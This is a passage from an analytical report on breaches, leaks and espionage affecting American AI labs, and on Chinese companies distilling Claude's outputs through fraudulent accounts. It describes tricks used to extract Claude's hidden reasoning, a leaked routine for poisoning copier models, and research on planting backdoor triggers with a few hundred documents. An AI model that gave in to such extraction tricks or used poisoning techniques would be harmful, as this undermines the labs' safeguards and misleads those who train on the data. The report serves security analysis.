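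A spy could use this data to choose targets for phishing emails, but nobody could use it to train a model. Phishing emails are more convincing when the sender knows where the recipient works and which service they use, and OpenAI warned customers to expect them.

### Anthropic's two mistakes in March 2026

On 26 March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic exposed about 3,000 unpublished items to the public, according to the security site BeyondMachines. They included draft blog posts about an unreleased model called Claude Mythos. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) credits the magazine Fortune with first reporting the model's existence. Draft announcements are among the least sensitive documents a lab has, but these revealed to competitors what Anthropic was about to release.

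A larger leak followed within days. Claude Code is a program that developers install on their computers so that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, can write and run software for them. Companies normally scramble the code of such programs before release to make it hard to read. But when Anthropic published version 2.1.88 to npm, a public software library, it accidentally included a file that let anyone reconstruct the original source code. Security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March and posted about it on X, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

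The Hacker News (2026) reported that the leak contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub, a site for sharing software, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or passwords. NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* described it as the second such leak in a year.

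Any Chinese company that wanted this code now has it. The leak runs to about ten thousand pages at fifty lines a page, five times as many pages as Linwei Ding took from Google. But it would help very little with training a model like Claude.

Claude Code runs on the customer's machine, where it collects the relevant files, sends them with the user's request to the model on Anthropic's servers, and carries out the commands that come back. None of this requires the training recipe, so Anthropic has no need to include it in the program. A rival could use the leaked code to build a better coding assistant around its own model and to see unannounced features, but it would still need a model as good as Claude.

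One part of the code did concern copying by rivals. Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a commission that advises Congress on China about a routine that Anthropic used "to poison models that try to copy their product". Poisoning a model generally means slipping misleading material into the data used to train it. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) does not explain how the routine worked, but it mentions research showing that as few as 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model. A routine of this kind would therefore not need to spoil much of the data a copier collects.

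Lohn said that Chinese readers of the leak "would not have missed" the routine. He was inferring this and did not cite a Chinese engineer who had found it, but with tens of thousands of copies in circulation he is very probably right. Copiers who know about a defence like this can look for the misleading material and filter it out, so the leak probably gave Chinese companies some practical help with distillation, even though it revealed little about Anthropic's training.

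### Training data from Mercor, and a way into Mythos

Labs buy much of their training data from other companies. One supplier is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce the data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library that connects programs to AI services. The infected versions were available for only about 40 minutes, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, but the attack still affected Mercor. The company described itself as "one of thousands of companies" hit, Nolan (2026) reported on 2 April in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*.

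Mercor has confirmed the breach but not its extent. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claims to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. The samples it published appear to include some of Mercor's staff messages. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI continued its projects and checked whether its training data had leaked. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

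This breach may have revealed more about training recipes than any other known incident. The tasks a lab orders from experts show which skills it wants its next model to have, and the grading instructions show what it counts as good work. Mercor serves several labs, so one break-in could reveal something about each of them. The data would not include the labs' training software or experiments, which they don't need to share with a supplier. Lapsus$ steals for money, so a Chinese company could conceivably have bought a copy, but no company or established outlet has reported such a sale.

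Another group of outsiders soon used the stolen Mercor data to gain access to an Anthropic model. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and restricted it to about 40 companies because it was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The same day, a few people in a private group on the chat service Discord began using it without permission. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's online location from details in the Mercor data about Anthropic's past practices.

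The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report later that month. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a supplier, so it may well have learned of the problem from journalists. The company also said the breach had not affected its own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

The Discord group could send requests to Mythos and read the answers, but that didn't give it the model's weights, and it would lose access once Anthropic cut off the connection. David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software company Contrast Security, still concluded that if a "random Discord online forum" could get in, the model had "already been breached by China".

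Lindner had some grounds for this. By his estimate, thousands of people at the 40 companies could use Mythos, and any of them might have let someone else in. China also had a motive, because it would have to steal Mythos to find out what the model could do, as Lohn testified. But the Discord group included a contractor, and Lindner had no evidence that a Chinese service had found a similar way in. If he is right, China could use one model for a while, and its engineers would learn what Mythos could do but not how Anthropic had made it.

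### Two ways into OpenAI's code

TeamPCP attacked again on 11 May 2026, this time through TanStack, a set of free tools for building websites, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Hit by TanStack Supply Chain Attack*. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the malware infected two employees' computers, entered some of the internal code repositories those employees could open, and copied out a limited number of passwords and keys. OpenAI reports that no other code or information was affected. The company had begun installing new protections after a similar earlier attack, but these two computers did not have them yet.

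No criminal group is known to have got further into a frontier lab's own code. The software searched for passwords, which it could use to spread, and took little else. A spy with the same access would have wanted the code and could have copied whatever the two employees could open. OpenAI has not said which projects that included.

OpenAI published its account on 13 May, two days after the attack. The repositories held the certificates that prove an app comes from OpenAI, so the company had to replace them and ask everyone who used its Mac apps to install an update by 12 June. It could hardly have done that without disclosing the attack, whereas the 2023 forum breach had required no action from customers.

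On 25 July, security researchers at a small company called Hacktron AI used two serious flaws together to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also reached some of OpenAI's private code, and describes the work as security testing. The public heard about it in September. Researchers usually wait some weeks before publishing a flaw so that the company can fix it first.

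An employee's ChatGPT account would be useful to a spy because people who work on AI presumably paste code, plans and unfinished ideas into it regularly. It would show the spy that person's work, but not the company's internal chats. Hacktron's researchers took over several accounts using two flaws and a commercially available AI model. A Chinese intelligence service, with far more people, could have found the same flaws earlier and would have kept them secret.

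### The group that borrowed an Anthropic employee's name

None of the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic or their suppliers in 2025 and 2026 has a known link to China. The clearest Chinese operation of that period to involve a lab's name was the campaign, mentioned earlier, against American policy researchers. *Hallucinating Credibility* (Proofpoint, 2026), published on 1 October, was the first public report on the group behind it, which Proofpoint calls TA419. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group has been trying since at least April 2025 to steal passwords from think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan.

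*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes an email that TA419 sent in February 2026 to an AI policy analyst at an American think tank. The group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked for feedback on the military use of Claude. In July, it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and later as a well-known economist. It invited experts to join an AI policy committee that did not exist, or to help with a Senate report on export controls. Anyone who showed interest received a link to a fake sign-in page.

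Proofpoint attributes the group to China because of its malicious software, the servers it used and its choice of targets, which fits what Chinese intelligence usually collects. The choice of targets is the weakest evidence, since other governments also want to know what the US government will do about AI.

TA419 approached fewer than ten people in the AI campaign. One was Alex Engler, a former White House official, who told Reuters that the email "felt slightly, nebulously off" and checked with others before he could be taken in. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) quotes Proofpoint as saying that the choice of targets suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone". Stan's article says the group wanted to understand policy rather than steal technology, but Proofpoint's word "alone" leaves open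 the possibility that it wants technology as well.

The campaign shows that Chinese hackers are interested in American AI policy, but it gives very little evidence about whether other Chinese hackers are already inside a lab. The hackers wanted the emails of policy experts, not anything from Anthropic, and used an Anthropic employee's name to win an analyst's trust. They could have had reason to do this even if the Chinese state could already read all of Anthropic's internal documents. Different parts of a government also run their own operations and may not share what they have.

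### How much did outsiders see, and for how long?

| Incident | What outsiders reached | Who was responsible | Known link to China | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, early 2023 | Staff messages about technology | An unidentified hacker | None | July 2024 |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Names and contact details of OpenAI's customers | An unidentified intruder | None | 17 days after Mixpanel noticed |
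| Anthropic drafts, March 2026 | Unpublished announcements and other items | Anthropic, by mistake | None | Within days |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code of one product | Anthropic, by mistake | None, but anyone could copy it | Within about a day |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Possibly labs' training data | TeamPCP; Lapsus$ claims the data | None | By 2 April 2026 |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Use of a restricted model | A private Discord group | None | Later that month |
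| TanStack, May 2026 | Passwords and keys in some OpenAI code repositories | TeamPCP | None | Two days after the attack |
| Hacktron, July 2026 | Employees' ChatGPT accounts and some private code | Security researchers | None | September 2026 |
| TA419, 2026 | Nothing inside a lab, as far as is known | Hackers whom Proofpoint links to China | Yes | October 2026 |

If one Chinese service had collected everything in this table, it would have some design discussions from 2023, the code of one product, a few passwords, perhaps some training data and a temporary chance to use Mythos. That would be valuable and might save a Chinese lab some experiments. But it would fall far short of full access, because it would include no model weights and only fragments of the American labs' current code and staff messages.

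The known access was also brief in the cases where its length has been reported. The Discord group used Mythos for part of a month, and OpenAI says it contained the TanStack attack quickly. The main gap is the forum breach, whose length is unknown. Stolen passwords can prolong access, because an intruder who uses them before the company changes them can set up another way in. OpenAI looked for signs of this after the TanStack attack and found none.

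But the public hears mostly about intruders who publicize their break-ins. Lapsus$ publishes samples because it wants money, and security researchers publish because it brings them customers. Companies have the strongest reason to disclose a breach when it affects their users, as the Mixpanel and TanStack attacks did. The theft of research notes or staff messages may not affect any customer, and OpenAI did not make one such theft public. California and New York have laws on reporting incidents at AI companies, though Lohn called their requirements "generic". Full access would consist largely of thefts that a lab could keep quiet, so the absence of a public report is only weak evidence against it.

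The people who got in during 2026 were criminals, hobbyists and a small security firm, none with the resources of a state. Between March and July, each obtained something that a lab or its supplier had meant to keep private. Chinese intelligence could very probably do as well if it tried, so the theft of particular secrets by outsiders is quite likely. To keep reading a lab's files, it would also have to stay hidden after getting in, which Chinese state hackers have done at other technology companies for months or even years.

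## What do Chinese intrusions at other technology companies suggest?

In December 2009, hackers stole source code from Google, which already employed some of the best security engineers in the world. Google traced the attack, part of a campaign known as Operation Aurora, to China. The campaign and later intrusions at Microsoft, the network-equipment maker F5, and a range of technology and law firms give a fair idea of what Chinese groups could do to a frontier lab.

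### Google's password system

The attack began with an instant message to a Google employee in China. The employee clicked on a link to a malicious website, and the intruders took over the employee's computer. From there they reached the computers of a team of developers at Google's headquarters in California, and then the team's code repository. They copied the code of Gaia, the system that checked users' passwords, in less than two days, according to a New York Times account that Deccan Herald reprinted in 2010. The intruders seemed to know the developers' names, which they may have found in Moma, an internal directory of what each employee worked on.

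Google detected the attack itself and announced it on 12 January 2010. According to Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), the hackers had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. Most of those companies never acknowledged being targeted. At one well-known Silicon Valley company, investigators found signs of intrusions going back more than two years.

Google thought a primary goal of the hackers was to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The Berkman Klein Center's *Aurora* reports that McAfee, a security company that analysed the attacks, thought it was to reach source code. In 2013, American officials revealed that the hackers had also reached a database of court orders for surveillance, The Japan Times (2013) reported. Those orders could have shown Chinese intelligence which of its agents the FBI was watching. So even though Google was unusually open about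 its breach, the public did not learn this important fact for more than three years.

### A key to almost any mailbox

In May 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email that Microsoft hosted for governments and companies. Google has linked at least one entity tied to this group to the hackers behind Aurora. The method again depended on a sign-in system. When someone signs in to a Microsoft mailbox, Microsoft issues a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail server admits anyone whose pass has a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of the keys, so it could forge passes.

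The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software made it work for organisations' accounts too. Together, these let the hackers open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. They targeted 22 organisations and about 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. These figures come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), which a US government panel wrote after interviewing Microsoft and several of the victims.

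The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. The State Department noticed them on 15 June, a month after the earliest access that Microsoft could identify. The intrusion may have started even earlier, but Microsoft normally kept its records for only 30 days. The State Department had paid extra for a detailed log of mailbox activity and had written its own alarm, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual activity. Few other victims had bought that log.

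Microsoft considered 46 explanations for how the hackers got the key. In September 2023, it published the one it thought most probable. It realised soon afterwards that it had no evidence for a central part of that explanation, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers got the key. It did know that Storm-0558 had been in its corporate network between April and August 2021, through the computer of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. The hackers had infected the computer before the purchase, and Microsoft gave the engineer a login without noticing the infection.

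Microsoft and the Board both attribute the intrusion to a group based in or affiliated with China. This case is the most worrying of these for an AI lab, because even if a lab guards its own network well, hackers can steal its staff's email through a supplier's mistake. But the hackers could have opened far more mailboxes than they did. Microsoft believes they limited themselves deliberately, weighing what they wanted against the risk of discovery.

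### Engineering secrets from F5

F5 sells BIG-IP, a line of products that direct and protect traffic on the networks of governments and large companies. On 9 August 2025, it learned that hackers working for a state had long-term access to the systems where its engineers developed BIG-IP and kept their technical notes. The hackers copied parts of the source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet fixed. F5's *Form 8-K* (2025), a disclosure to the US securities regulator, also says the company found no sign of access to its financial records, its customer-support cases or the code of NGINX, another of its products.

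F5 did not name the country, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that it was China and that the hackers had been inside for at least twelve months, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Potentially ‘catastrophic’ cyber firm breach blamed on China* (2025). Bloomberg later reported that they had entered in late 2023 through a flaw in F5's own software, according to Security Boulevard's *Suspected Chinese Hackers Spent a Year-Plus Inside F5 Systems* (2025). If so, they had access for about twenty months. The attribution is weaker than in the Microsoft case because it rests on anonymous sources, though F5 also sent customers a guide to finding a piece of malware that Chinese hackers use.

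Intruders can evidently take current code and engineers' working notes from a technology company for a year or more without the company knowing. F5 sells security products, yet its security chief described its controls as "uneven" in *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025). An equivalent intrusion at a frontier lab might yield some training code and research notes. That intrusion would be on the fourth rung of the ladder, lasting access to some systems.

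F5 disclosed the breach on 15 October, more than nine weeks after learning of it. The US Justice Department had decided in September that a delay was justified, which the regulator's rules allow when disclosure would endanger national security or public safety. A listed AI lab could likewise be legally allowed to delay disclosing a serious breach.

### The BRICKSTORM campaign

The malicious software in F5's guide was BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden program that lets intruders back in). Google's security arm, Mandiant, has investigated it since March 2025 at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. The hackers install it on devices such as firewalls and on the servers that manage a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical machines). Most of this equipment cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops, and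 security teams often forget it exists.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intrusion usually proceeds. The hackers get onto a device at the edge of the network, collect an administrator's password there, and use it to enter the server that manages the virtual machines. In at least two cases, they then copied whole virtual machines that held passwords and searched the copies without switching them on, so the security software inside never ran. With genuine passwords, they could log in as employees. In several of the intrusions investigated, they downloaded code repositories, and they often read the email of selected people, sometimes developers and system administrators.

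At one company, the hackers installed a new copy of the backdoor after the company had started to investigate, and set it to stay inactive until a date months later. In several cases they had removed the backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. Mandiant attributes the campaign to a group it calls UNC5221 and to related groups, all of which it suspects are connected with China.

| Target | What the hackers took | Time inside | How the victim found out | Who blames China |
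|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2009 | Source code of its password system | Under two days for the theft of the code | Google detected the attack | Google |
| Organisations using Microsoft's email, 2023 | Email, including 60,000 State Department messages | At least six weeks | The State Department's own alarm | Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board |
| F5, 2025 | Parts of its source code and notes on unfixed flaws | At least a year, reportedly since late 2023 | F5 has not explained | Anonymous sources; F5 blames an unnamed state |
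| Technology, law and other firms (BRICKSTORM) | Code repositories and selected mailboxes | 393 days on average | Forensic searches, some of them in backups | Mandiant, which calls the link suspected |

### How long do intruders stay hidden?

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Kutscher's *M-Trends 2026* reports a median of 14 days in the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. That figure is weak evidence against the claim of full access, because it comes mostly from criminals, who often work fast and reveal themselves when they demand a ransom. The median for espionage was 122 days. The BRICKSTORM figure is even longer, but it is a mean, which a few very long stays can raise, so it is not strictly comparable with the medians.

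All these figures leave out the intrusions that nobody has found, and they miss more of the intrusions by groups that are better at hiding. Suppose hackers enter a hundred companies on the same day. Fifty companies discover them after a year, and the other fifty still haven't after ten. Investigators who average the known cases will report a dwell time of one year, although the true average is at least five and a half years.

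The discovered intrusions may have lasted longer than reported. Many companies keep logs for only 90 days, so if hackers have been inside for a year, the record of their arrival is gone, and investigators have to date the intrusion from whatever traces survive. For this reason, Yoder and colleagues often could not establish how the BRICKSTORM hackers first got in.

Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reported in September 2025 that Google expected companies to keep finding traces of the campaign for at least two more years. Detection may also be getting harder. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reported that Google's researchers had found China-linked hackers installing AI models on cloud networks they had breached, which helps conceal their activity.

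We can't tell from any of this how many intrusions remain undiscovered, because the statistics would look the same whether or not the second fifty companies in the example existed. Dwell time also doesn't measure how much the hackers took. The Aurora hackers needed less than two days to copy one of Google's most sensitive programs, while an intruder could spend a year in a company's network and read only three lawyers' email.

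### Could the same happen at a frontier lab?

A lab keeps the same kinds of material that these hackers took: code in repositories, engineers' notes on shared platforms, and email. It is also a more attractive target than most of the victims. It would not be surprising if Chinese hackers had spent months inside part of at least one American lab's network, possibly without the lab knowing.

Some of these methods may not work against AI labs. The BRICKSTORM hackers prefer to target virtual-machine servers that a company manages itself, and a young lab that rents most of its computing from cloud providers may have few of them. But Microsoft's experience suggests that renting offers limited protection, since a provider's mistake can expose all its customers at once.

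These precedents make an intrusion more plausible at every lab, but they don't show that one has happened at any of them. Chinese groups have also failed in some attempts, and few of those failures are public.

The cases also fall well short of full access. F5's intruders took parts of the code for one product family. The BRICKSTORM hackers targeted particular mailboxes. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any Exchange Online mailbox but opened a tiny fraction of them. Intruders, like insiders, are easier to notice the more they copy. An intelligence service might accept more risk for a target as valuable as a frontier lab, but that would make a long stay less likely. To read nearly everything, month after month, China's hackers would have to both stay a long time and copy very heavily, and none of these four intrusions is known to have combined the two.

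### From the spy to the company

Full access also requires the material to reach Chinese AI companies. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese company received the code from Google or F5. The trail of the Google code ends at servers the hackers used at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company that knew nothing about it. Intelligence services have their own uses for source code. The hackers behind BRICKSTORM are known for searching stolen code for flaws and using them to hack the customers of the company that wrote it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

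The best evidence that Chinese intelligence steals for Chinese industry comes from the aircraft engine industry. Xu Yanjun, the Ministry of State Security officer whom Belgian police arrested in 2018, wanted GE Aviation's composite engine fan module, which no other company had managed to duplicate. He asked a GE engineer for "system specification, design process" information, and GE and the FBI let him have a two-page document. He then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer, presumably to choose from it.

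A spy cannot easily judge which engine documents matter, so he needs advice from people who build engines. American prosecutors said Xu had such advice. The scheme ran with "full coordination between the MSS and China's aviation entities", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. While MSS officers took visiting aviation employees to dinner, Xu and his colleagues worked to hack or copy the computers the employees had left in their hotel rooms.

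Xu also used insiders to carry out intrusions. He recruited employees at a French engine maker's plant in China, and in 2013 he had one of them put malware on a visiting French colleague's computer, hoping to reach the company's network in France. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Hackers, Agents in Plot to Hack Aerospace Tech From US Companies* adds that when the company discovered the malware, the insiders warned the service, helping it hide its involvement. At the time, a Chinese state-owned company was developing a comparable engine.

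In 2009, the state-owned aircraft maker COMAC chose an engine from CFM, a joint venture of GE and the French company Safran, for its new airliner, the C919. The security firm CrowdStrike found that the Chinese government almost immediately told COMAC and another state-owned company to produce a domestic version, according to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*. From about 2010 to 2015, a group that CrowdStrike calls Turbine Panda broke into several companies that made parts for the C919. The Chinese engine that followed, the CJ-1000AX, resembles CFM's in its dimensions and blade design.

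Sources differ on how certain it is that COMAC got the stolen data. NDIA's *How China Conducts Cyber Industrial Espionage* (2019), from an American defence-industry association, cites CrowdStrike and states as fact that the hackers passed the data to COMAC for reverse engineering. Security Affairs' *China-linked cyberspies Turbine PANDA targeted aerospace firms for years* says researchers suspect that the Chinese manufacturer benefited. The weaker wording seems right because nobody has published a record of the handover, although the timing and the similar design point strongly towards a transfer and the prosecutors' account of Xu's methods supports it.

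If COMAC and its partners did receive the data, it did not quickly end their reliance on Western suppliers. Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine* reported that in January 2026, more than ten years after the hacking campaign, the Chinese engine was still awaiting certification and the C919 still flew on CFM's engines. Engine makers depend on materials and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy from documents. AI companies would still need enough chips to use a stolen training method, but they would probably benefit faster because their engineers can test it within days and don't need an aviation regulator's approval.

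No published indictment or government report traces secrets from an American frontier lab through Chinese intelligence to a Chinese AI company. The aviation precedent may also apply only partly to AI. COMAC belongs to the state, which had ordered it to help build an engine, so the ministry had an obvious recipient for stolen secrets. DeepSeek and Alibaba are private companies that compete with each other, and their engineers change employers and publish research, so a secret the ministry shared with them could easily spread. The ministry could limit that risk by dealing with a few trusted people at one company.

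The lack of a known AI case is only modest evidence that no transfer has happened. Xu's agents attacked the French engine maker in 2013, and the public learned of it in 2018, when American prosecutors filed charges. A similar operation that began at an AI lab in 2024 might not become public until about 2029.

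## Why do Chinese labs copy model outputs if they have the originals?

American AI labs and three US government agencies say that Chinese AI companies have been collecting American chatbots' answers in bulk since late 2024 and training their own models on them. This is called distillation, and at the alleged scale it takes thousands of accounts and constant work to get around bans. A company that already had an American lab's weights, code and documents would seem to have little reason to go to this trouble, so the alleged campaigns seem to be evidence against full access.

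### How distillation works

Suppose a company wants its model to get better at fixing software. It prepares fifty thousand programming problems and sends them to Claude through ordinary accounts. It saves the answers, runs the code in them and throws away the answers whose code fails. Then it trains its own model (the student) on the problems and the remaining answers from Claude (the teacher).

The training goes token by token, a token being a word or part of a word. For a question *x* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training program computes the student's error as

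error = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. A token to which the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the error, and one to which it gave 90% adds only 0.1. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total over many thousands of answers. The student comes to write much as the teacher does, even on questions that nobody put to the teacher.

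A teacher model can also grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek had Claude score answers against set criteria. The scores were for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid these subjects.

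Answers are most useful for training when they include the model's reasoning. Before replying, a model like Claude writes a chain of thought, a draft in which it tries out approaches and corrects mistakes. A model trained on these drafts can learn the method as well as the result. American labs therefore hide the drafts or show only a summary, and distillers try to extract them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one company told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Another tried more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

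Moonshot and DeepSeek found a weakness in how Claude's service stores its reasoning. The service sends customers a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning, and uses it to look the reasoning up later in the conversation. The two companies saved these references, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text.

Distillation passes on skills and habits, but the student model has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's. The teacher's answers don't contain the lab's training code, staff messages, failed experiments or release plans. Outsiders can occasionally work out a little about how a model is built by querying it. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this approach to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, which is still far from a working copy of either model. OpenAI then changed its service to block the method.

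### What the labs and the US government allege

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American labs, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes a passage about accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting around OpenAI's restrictions by sending requests through other services that hid their source. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the committee in April that Google and xAI had made similar complaints.

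On 23 February, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

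Later in the year, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, Lawfare reported. Anthropic's September report puts Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The figures imply that Alibaba averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, more than three times the earlier rate. Either the campaign sped up or Anthropic later found traffic it had missed.

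| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported February 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
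| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

These counts all come from Anthropic. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a shell company that resold American models to collect such transcripts.

The exchange counts are a better measure of how heavily the companies used Claude than of how much their models learned from it, because an exchange isn't the same as a training example. A coding assistant can generate dozens of exchanges during one task, and Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. DeepSeek and Moonshot also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as the work of their own models.

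Anthropic is well placed to know about this traffic because it went through Anthropic's own service, and the company says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. But Anthropic competes with these companies and favours limits on chip sales to China, and nobody outside it has published a check of its figures. DeepSeek has disputed one version of the charge. Its researchers told peer reviewers of their paper on the R1 model, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web data might have included some AI-written text.

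On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the "critical core" of how these companies developed models.

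The advisory's main charge matches what the labs themselves report, but some details in its lists of models can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, long after DeepSeek first published R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the dates still don't fit. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b as one of Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI gives away that model's weights.

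### Beijing's role and its reply

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this was an inference and that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but does not direct it. An earlier White House memo from April, quoted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". Anthropic attributes the campaigns to particular companies and doesn't allege that the state ordered them, though it warns that the Chinese military and intelligence services could use the resulting models.

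Some of the traffic suggests that the Chinese state was not closely supervising these campaigns, since officials directing them would probably not have let military and police data go to an American company. One Moonshot customer that Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military uploaded surveillance records of a person in Chengdu, and Moonshot forwarded them to Claude. DeepSeek also forwarded Claude requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau.

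China rejects the accusations. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said on 9 September that the United States should "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). She also said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, 2026, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*). The Chinese embassy had called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

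*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, reports a fuller answer from the commerce ministry. The ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It also described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and had said in July that many American companies distill Chinese models.

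That reply is more a defence of distillation than a denial, and it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. The comparison with American companies is also weak where Chinese developers allow distillation, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly does. The charge of a double standard is stronger on training data, because authors and publishers are suing American labs for using their work to train models without permission.

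### Is it theft of trade secrets?

Headlines often describe distillation as stealing secrets. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also calls the culprits "China-backed", while the White House memo used the phrase "based in China". Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* covers the September advisory. TechRadar reported that the US State Department accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property in a cable to its posts abroad. Someone who reads only the headlines might think the US government has confirmed Chinese spying inside the labs.

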